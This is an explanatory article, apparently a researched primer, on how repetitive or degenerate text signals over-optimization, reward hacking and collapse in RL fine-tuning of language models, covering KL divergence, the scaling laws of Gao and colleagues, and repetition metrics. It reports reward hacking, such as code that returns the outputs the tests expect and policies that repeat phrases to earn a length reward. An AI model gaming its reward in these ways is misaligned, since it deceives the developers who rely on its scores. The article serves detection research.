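# Degenerate text as an early warning of over-optimization in RL fine-tuning

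## RL fine-tuning and the ways it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to make its models follow instructions, and developers have since used it to train models that reason at length about mathematics and code. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. If a run goes on too long against a flawed score, or if the updates become unstable, the model can end up worse than it was a few hundred steps earlier. Sometimes the damage shows in the text: it repeats itself, never ends, grows longer, or uses fewer and fewer different words. Such degenerate text is easy to detect, but its value as a warning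 depends on when it appears and what else can cause it.

### One training step

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one of them. Generation stops when the software draws the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or the response reaches a length limit. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek set that limit at 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and at 32,768 and later 65,536 for the reasoning model R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

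Researchers call the model under training the policy, and a response sampled from it during training a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the training algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), whose steps run as follows. The training program picks a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of rollouts for each prompt. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a reward $r_i$. The program then turns rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group:

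$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Finally, the update raises the probability, in context, of tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage. The next step begins with fresh rollouts from the updated policy.

If one of four rollouts on an arithmetic problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the reward would contribute nothing to the update. In this form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a pointlessly repeated sentence in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.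 R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, or about five million responses, so even small effects could add up.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm, differs from GRPO mainly in the baseline it uses to evaluate a rollout. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from each point in a response. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO doesn't need one because it uses the group's average as the baseline. Both algorithms limit the update by clipping. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability, relative to its value at sampling time, has moved outside a set range in the direction the advantage favours.

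### Where the reward comes from

For open-ended tasks such as conversation, developers usually train a reward model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI paid labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. It then trained a network to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score, so that the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even a perfect copy of their judgments would be a noisy guide.

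Scoring is simpler in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek used only this kind of rule-based scoring for R1-Zero because it had seen learned reward models exploited in large-scale RL. For the general-purpose R1, it also used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to the same exploitation.

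A checker can also be flawed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built exact rewards from executable rules, then degraded the checker in seven specified ways. Training against one of the degraded versions lowered the true reward in every replication run. So the reward that training maximizes, whatever its source, is best thought of as a proxy reward. The gold reward is a more trusted measure that training never uses, such as human ratings or a held-out test suite. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), it was a large reward model that stood in for human judges.

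### Distance from the reference model

Before RL starts, developers set aside a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. The usual measure of how far the policy has since moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a response. The KL is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the policy gives a sampled token probability 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.4, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the difference for that response.

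The KL divergence is asymmetric because it is averaged over the policy's own responses. As Lambert explains in *Regularization*, it grows large when the policy often writes responses that the reference model would almost never write, while responses the policy has dropped have little effect. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten good answers and the policy keeps only one of them. The KL is then only log 10, about 2.3 nats, even though the policy has lost all its variety.

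Most training objectives include a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used such a penalty to keep the policy from straying too far from the original model. In RL from human feedback, PPO implementations usually deduct the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in 2024 but to 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL measured only the drift since the last replacement. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent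 based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), which did so to let the policy explore more freely. A low or missing KL reading may therefore reflect these choices more than the state of the policy.

### Over-optimization, reward hacking and training collapse

Over-optimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls. For example, a developer might train a summarizer against a reward model that gives thorough summaries slightly higher scores. The summaries might improve for 300 steps, then fill up with qualifications, and readers would like them less while the score kept rising.

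Overfitting looks similar but is a different fault. A model is overfitted if it has memorized the answers to 500 training problems and fails on new ones. The measure is sound, but the skill does not carry over to new examples. Lambert's *Over Optimization* contrasts this with over-optimization, in which the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right thing to measure. Scoring the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore expose overfitting, but the over-optimized summarizer will still score highly.

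Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy earns proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task. A coding model rewarded for passing tests is hacking its reward if it writes a function that just returns the outputs the tests expect. It may do so from the tenth training step, without any earlier period of real improvement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Definitions differ on how poor that performance must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring only when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that standard, a summarizer whose true quality rose from 50 to 70 and then fell to 65 is over-optimized but has not hacked its reward. The behavioural sense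 is more useful for someone reading rollouts, since an exploit can be obvious in single responses long before the average true reward falls below its starting point.

Training collapse is a sharp fall in reward and accuracy caused by unstable updates, whether or not the reward is flawed. For example, a mathematics model trained with an error-free checker might solve 60% of its problems at step 500 but only 2% at step 540, after a few oversized updates. The proxy reward falls along with accuracy.

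*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides clear evidence that training can collapse without any fault in the reward. The software that samples rollouts and the software that computes updates often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice with the same reward, once with an ordinary sampling engine and once with an engine that removed this discrepancy. The ordinary run improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run without the discrepancy reached a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

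The categories overlap at the edges, and a single failure can be both an exploited reward and a defect of the training algorithm. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in a text-based household game and added a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. At first, every attempt failed in most groups, so rewards within those groups differed mainly in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO formula above, scaled these tiny differences up to full size. Prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to zero. Removing the division but keeping the bonus brought performance back to the level of a run without the bonus.

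### One symptom, several causes

Four signs of degenerate text recur in accounts of failed runs. First, a response repeats the same phrase or passage over and over. Second, rollouts hit the length limit without an EOS token, or stop before the answer is complete. Third, responses get longer on average without a matching gain in quality. Fourth, vocabulary narrows, so the model uses fewer different words and its responses become more alike. This narrowing can accompany what *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes as the concentration of probability on a limited subset of tokens.

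No type of degenerate text is enough on its own to identify the cause, and repetition is the clearest example. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to RL on one or a few GPUs, lists repetition as a form of reward hacking. The reward includes credit for surface features such as length or keywords, the KL penalty is weak, and the policy drifts into loops while the reward holds steady or climbs. But *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports meaningless repeated patterns from a run that had become unstable, with exploding gradients, after the training forcibly cut responses short. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), runs that had been stable for hundreds of steps broke down once the pressure to shorten answers passed a certain point. Response length rose sharply, accuracy fell to zero,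 and the outputs became pure repetition.

Some models loop before any RL training. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found loops in every open reasoning model they tested at low temperature, where sampling strongly favours the most probable token. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger one looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model. A developer who starts RL from such a model and first checks for loops at step 200 may wrongly conclude that RL caused them.

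Other measurements help to identify why the text is degenerating. A proxy reward that rises as the text gets worse suggests a flaw in the reward, while a sharp drop suggests unstable training. Measuring how often the reference model loops on the same prompts and at the same temperature shows how much looping was present before RL fine-tuning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a rising reward can also hide a growing share of hacked answers.

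### What counts as an early warning

A sign can be accurate and still come too late, a point De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) make about loops within a single response in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. Every looping response in their data ran to the length limit, so a rule that flags responses at that limit separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. But it can never warn of a loop, because it flags the response only after the loop has begun. Their test fixes in advance the share of healthy responses that may set off an alarm (5% in the main results), then measures how often the first alarm comes before the first token of the loop.

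The same demands apply to a whole training run, with time measured in steps. The sign has to appear before the damage, which means before the gold reward peaks in over-optimization and before the reward plunges in collapse. It also has to be rare in runs that turn out well. Suppose that ten runs in a hundred go bad, and that a sign appears in nine of those ten but also in nine of the ninety healthy ones. Half of the eighteen alarms are then false, and a developer who stopped every flagged run would lose as many good runs as bad. Response length can easily cause false alarms because it can rise or fall in healthy runs. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily while its accuracy on a competition mathematics test climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a developer who stopped runs for growing length alone would have ended one of the best-known successes of RL fine-tuning. In the healthy run that *JustRL* (2025)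 describes, responses shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000.

Few published warning signs come with figures for both lead time and false alarms. Wang reports both for a rule based on how rewards vary within groups, which flagged three collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. That is a good record, but the sample is very small. Verma says warnings usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, but his five signals are mostly internal quantities such as entropy, KL and gradient size. Only one, the rate of badly formatted outputs, comes from the text itself. He adds that entropy falls before the responses visibly degrade, and he places the nonsense text of repetition hacking in the same stretch of training, steps 50 to 150, as the drop in an independent judge's score. If he is right, degenerate text may often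 appear only once trouble is under way, which is still useful to a developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint.

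## What distance from the reference model says about quality

Research on over-optimization usually plots quality against KL, the distance between the policy and the reference model. Experiments since 2020 have found that the curve has a regular shape, but the KL at which quality starts to fall differs from one setup to the next. A developer therefore can't use a single KL value for every setup to check whether repetitive or narrowing text appears before or after quality starts to fall.

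### OpenAI's over-optimized summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used PPO and a reward model to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a series of policies on an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

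The published samples come from a policy at a KL of 250. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In its summary of a post about a landlord who would not repair a fridge, the landlord also "stubbornly postponees", "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and the summary ended with "pls halp". The same misspelled verb appears in summaries about a work computer and about unemployment, and nearly every sample contains "negatively effecting" and profanity. The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

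In effect, the policy had learned one high-scoring template and was changing only the details. Each summary contains little repetition, so a test for loops within a response would probably flag none of them, but the shared template is obvious when you read two or three summaries side by side.

A flaw in a later reward model from the same project suggests where the pleas for help may have come from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

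A KL of 250 nats is very large for text this short. The human summaries in the training data were at most 48 tokens long, and 250 nats over 48 tokens is about 5.2 nats per token. At that rate, the policy gave its chosen tokens, on a geometric average, roughly 180 times the probability that the reference model gave them. The samples therefore come from the far end of the curve and don't show what the text looked like when human preference had just begun to fall, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

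### A formula for the rise and fall

Human labels are too expensive for tracing such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues took their gold reward from a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It ranked 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the rankings to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell along a curve that they fitted with

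$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setup. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) Early in training the $\alpha$ term dominates and quality rises. The logarithm grows as the policy moves away from the initial policy, until it cancels the gain.

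The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which are illustrative values and not from any experiment, the gold reward peaks at $d^* = e^{2.33}$, or about 10.3. The KL there is the square of that, about 106 nats, and the gold reward is about 3.1. The formula gives zero gain again at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. This is always $e$ times the peak distance, so the KL is about 7.4 times the peak KL, or 786 nats in this example.

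The curve is broad near its peak. At half the peak KL the gold reward is already 95% of its maximum, and at twice the peak KL it is still 92%. In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If such a run peaked at step 1,000, its gold reward would stay within 8% of the maximum from about step 710 to step 1,410, and the whole gain would be gone by about step 2,700. A sign that appeared 200 steps after the peak would still come before most of the decline.

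The evidence for the formula is good but has gaps. Its strongest test used best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues chose a similar formula for this method, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They made no advance prediction for RL, where they chose the formula after seeing the curves. The RL formula also has an infinite slope at zero distance, so it can't be right for the first steps of a run. The gold reward itself came from a model, so the experiments could not measure any gap between that model and human judgment.

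The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. One best-of-n example used a riddle about what is full of holes but holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. The tornado answer is short and grammatical and ends normally, so checks for the usual signs of degenerate text would miss it. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, which helps explain why the text stayed fluent while the answer got worse.

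Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. The penalty made the policy stop at a smaller distance, much as ending the run early would, but the text was no better at any given distance. The proxy reward at that distance was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

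### Why the peak moves

The peak distance depends exponentially on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so small changes in the constants move it a long way. Keeping the illustrative $\alpha = 1$:

| $\beta$ | Peak distance $d^*$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.2 |

Reward models of different sizes produce this kind of shift. In the RL experiments of Gao and colleagues, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy got larger. So a KL of 100 nats could be well past the peak in gold reward with a small reward model and well short of it with a large one. More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size made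 little difference, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL.

The relationship between KL and quality also depends on the training method. The KL of best-of-n sampling has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives only about 10 nats at n = 60,000. RL needs a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also over-optimizes at a larger KL. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially.

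The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on the Reddit summaries, with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The gold measure was how often OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, even after a correction for length. With weak constraints on KL, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

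The formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, did about as well. The evidence therefore supports the claim that quality rises and then falls as $d$ grows more firmly than it supports the logarithm in the formula. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with a method called IPO, showed little or no over-optimization.

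These methods have no reward model to exploit, so Rafailov and colleagues looked for the cause in the preference data, which covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Suppose the data contains one vote for response A over B, one for B over A, and nothing about response C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the training loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The loss is the same whether A and B have a probability of 50% each or 1% each, with the other 98% on C. So training can move probability onto text that no one has judged.

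The most recent study of these curves asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the average gain $\Delta$ in gold reward satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At first the KL budget limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data is the limit, and moving further can't raise the bound but may lead to over-optimization. With $p = 1$, the crossover comes at about 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. So 500 times as much data not quite doubles the useful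 distance, and it raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, so for that proxy the growth is clearly slow but its exact form is uncertain. The researchers selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model rather than training policies with RL. For best-of-n sampling, that corresponds to a KL of at most about 8 nats. RL uses much more KL, so their budgets can't serve as thresholds for an RL run.

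### Longer responses have more KL

KL also depends on the length of the response. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

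Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. If the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response has a KL of 10 nats and a 1,500-token response has a KL of 30 nats, even though the average drift per token is the same.

This makes it hard to use KL as an independent check on response length. Suppose a reasoning model's answers grow from 500 to 1,500 tokens because it has learned to check its work. Its KL will triple, and on a chart of KL alone the run will seem to be approaching over-optimization quickly. Length also distorts comparisons between tasks. The 250 nats that accompanied nonsense in a 48-token summary would be only about 0.03 nats per token in an 8,000-token math solution, and nothing in the 2020 experiment suggests that such a solution would be bad.

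Dividing the distance from the reference model by response length removes the effect of length but can hide real changes. If the policy's behaviour changes at only ten decisive tokens in an 8,000-token response, the average will barely move. A repetition loop can even lower the average, since repeated text is easy for both models to predict. Logging the total, the per-token average and the response length together is safer.

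### The reported KL is an estimate

No one can compute the exact KL between two large language models, because that would mean summing over every possible response. The usual substitute is to sample some responses and average their log-probability ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) examined this estimate in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. It is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample, and it can be negative even though the true KL never is.

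Training software often uses other estimators. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares three, known as K1, K2 and K3. For a sampled token, let $\ell$ be the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and let $w$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Then

$$K_1 = \ell, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad K_3 = \ell + w - 1$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.8, K1 is −0.69, K2 is 0.24 and K3 is 0.31. Over many samples, K1 and K3 average to the KL, but K2 does not. When the software differentiates them as part of the loss, however, only K2 pushes the policy in the right direction on average. An estimator that is good for monitoring drift may therefore be a poor choice for penalizing it. GRPO uses K3 in its loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that this gives a biased gradient.

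K3 is never negative, which makes its chart easier to read, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. Suppose the policy now rarely ends its responses, and gives the EOS token a probability of 0.001 at a point where the reference model gives it 0.9. If the policy does sample EOS there, that single token adds about 892 to K3. A sudden spike in the logged KL may therefore come from one token in one response. Amini and colleagues recommend comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, not just for the token that was drawn. This estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate.

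Another error arises when the rollouts come from a slightly older copy of the policy, as often happens in large training systems. All the KL methods that *A Comedy of Estimators* examines are biased in that case, and an exact correction for whole responses becomes very noisy when the responses are long. Two teams that both report a KL of 20 may therefore have used different estimators and different reference models, and one may have averaged over tokens while the other summed.

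### Large exploits at small distances

Even a perfectly measured KL can't rule out reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than in any exponential decay. It proves that if the reference model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. When true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the reference model.

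A made-up example shows how proxy reward can rise sharply while KL stays small. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model has a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so a reward above one million has probability $10^{-18}$. Now suppose the policy produces such a response once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 100, because one ten-thousandth of a million is 100. The KL is roughly $10^{-4} \times \log(10^{14})$, or 0.003 nats. The other 9,999 responses are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes, and someone who read a few hundred rollouts would probably see nothing wrong.

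This can't happen if the reward is light-tailed, because the possible gain in proxy reward then shrinks to zero along with the KL. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL, and it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed something worse.

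If reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain the falling quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because the responses that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad ones. The summaries from 2020 fit that explanation, since the features that raised their scores also made them worse to read. Kwa and colleagues also say it is possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails and the open ones did not.

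A reward with an upper limit, such as a checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, rules out the extreme case but still allows exploits that need only a small KL from the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses a trick to fool the checker in one response in a hundred. A policy that uses the trick in every response, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. That is less than a twentieth of the 106 nats at the peak of the illustrative curve.

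## Repetition

A response is repetitive when it repeats words or sentences without adding anything. In the extreme case, a loop, the model writes one passage over and over, often until it reaches the length limit. Milder repetition might be a stock phrase in every paragraph or an argument that the model keeps restating. Similarity across responses, as in OpenAI's over-optimized summaries, is a separate sign, loss of diversity.

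Mild repetition can turn into a loop. Pipis and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on a competition problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept re-deriving that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated a single statement without ever moving on. A test for exact copies would detect only the last stage.

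### Counting repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest measure of repetition is the share of n-grams in a response that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct n-grams}}{\text{total n-grams}}$$

The text "the answer is four so the answer is four so the answer is four" has 14 words and therefore 12 three-word sequences. Only five of these are distinct, so the score is 1 − 5/12, or 0.58. The sentence "the answer is four so the sum of the two sides must be even" also has 14 words, but all 12 sequences are distinct, so the score is 0.

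The choice of n matters because short sequences such as "it follows that" recur in any long text, while long ones rarely recur unless the model is copying itself. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A model stuck on a five-token phrase meets that threshold after about 125 tokens, but one stuck on a 100-token paragraph needs more than 1,900. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead slides a window along the response and records the largest n-gram overlap between windows. This can also detect reasoning that repeats with some of the wording changed.

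All such scores tend to rise with length, even in good writing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three definitions of looping and found that all of them mostly measured length. Even a rate per token had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.85 with the number of words, so dividing by length did not solve the problem. A fine-tuned model appeared to loop 29 times less than its base model, but the difference was entirely due to length. The researchers then redefined or dropped any measure whose correlation with length reached 0.6. The length effect matters in RL because responses often grow during healthy training. A developer can reduce it by scoring the same number of tokens from every response and comparing answers to the same prompts.

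### The compression test

*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang et al., 2026) detects loops with zlib, a common file-compression program that replaces repeated strings with short pointers to an earlier copy. The test takes the last 10,000 characters of a long response and divides their original size by their compressed size. A response counts as repetitive if this ratio is above 10, and the repetition rate is the share of rollouts that are repetitive. Ordinary English prose has a ratio of roughly 2 to 3. A 60-character sentence repeated to fill the window has a far higher ratio, because zlib stores the sentence once and then little more than pointers.

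The compression test doesn't require choosing n, and its high threshold should keep false alarms rare, but it detects loops late. If ordinary prose compresses 2.5 times, a loop has to fill more than three-quarters of the window before the ratio passes 10, which takes around 2,000 tokens. By the same estimate, the test would miss a model that keeps rewriting a 4,000-character derivation, because a single copy already compresses to about 1,600 characters. The test can't flag short responses, so a developer training a summarizer would need a smaller window.

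### Repetition that does useful work

Tables and code can get a high n-gram score from legitimate repetition. Every row of a table may contain the same labels and units, and a set of software tests may call one function 20 times with different inputs. Whole sentences repeated back to back are better evidence of a fault, since people almost never write them. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 0.02% in a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

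Repeated checking is harder to judge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, to a base model and its fine-tuned version. The penalty suppressed loops in both, but the base model's accuracy hardly changed (−0.4 percentage points), while the fine-tuned model's fell by 9.7 points. The paper concludes that the base model looped when it had no useful text to produce, while the fine-tuned model's repeated passages were part of its reasoning. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because the penalty discouraged the model from reusing numbers or variable names it needed.

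Lee and colleagues found the opposite association in a different model. Among answers to competition problems of similar length, the wrong ones contained more recomputation, where the model derived the same number three or more times. Models prone to this often reached the right answer, confirmed it several times and then abandoned it. So a repetition score can't distinguish useful checks from useless ones. A developer who sees the score rise should compare the scores of correct and incorrect responses, and read some of the high-scoring ones.

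### Why a loop keeps going

Language models become more likely to repeat a sentence each time they repeat it. Xu and colleagues showed this by feeding a 750-million-parameter model a sentence copied 100 times and recording the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the token probabilities were higher in the second copy than in the first. Probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The effect appeared even in "sentences" of random tokens, but it was stronger in sentences to which the model initially gave a high probability. Models usually generate such high-probability sentences, especially at low temperature. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated the experiment on a sentence about a cemetery and found that the probabilities quickly approached their ceiling.

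When the probability of repeating each token is close to 1, small increases can make a loop much longer. Suppose a model is looping on a 20-token sentence and gives each next repeated token a probability of 0.99. It has an 82% chance of completing another copy, so it will write four or five more on average. At 0.999, it will average about 50 more. At 0.9999, it will average about 500, or 10,000 tokens, which is more than many length limits allow. A training run that gradually raises these probabilities may therefore show little repetition for a long time and then a great deal.

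Models probably learn to repeat because words tend to recur in ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model therefore predicts such text better if it raises the probability of words it has just seen. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that models also fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what comes next.

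Pipis and colleagues explain mathematically how difficulty leads to loops. Suppose the training text continues with the next useful step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four other plausible ones, it does best in training by spreading the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely option, and at low temperature the model will choose it repeatedly.

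Their measurements fit this account. When decoding always picked the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. Repetition may therefore increase when a run moves to harder prompts, even if its reward and updates are sound. Using the same prompts for every measurement avoids mistaking this increase for over-optimization.

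### How a reward can favour repetition

RL can make occasional repetition frequent if repetitive responses score well. The most obvious cause is a reward that increases with length. During training of the medical model described in *Gazal-R1* (2025), the policy began repeating phrases to increase its length-based reward. The developers then penalized responses with too few distinct three-word sequences.

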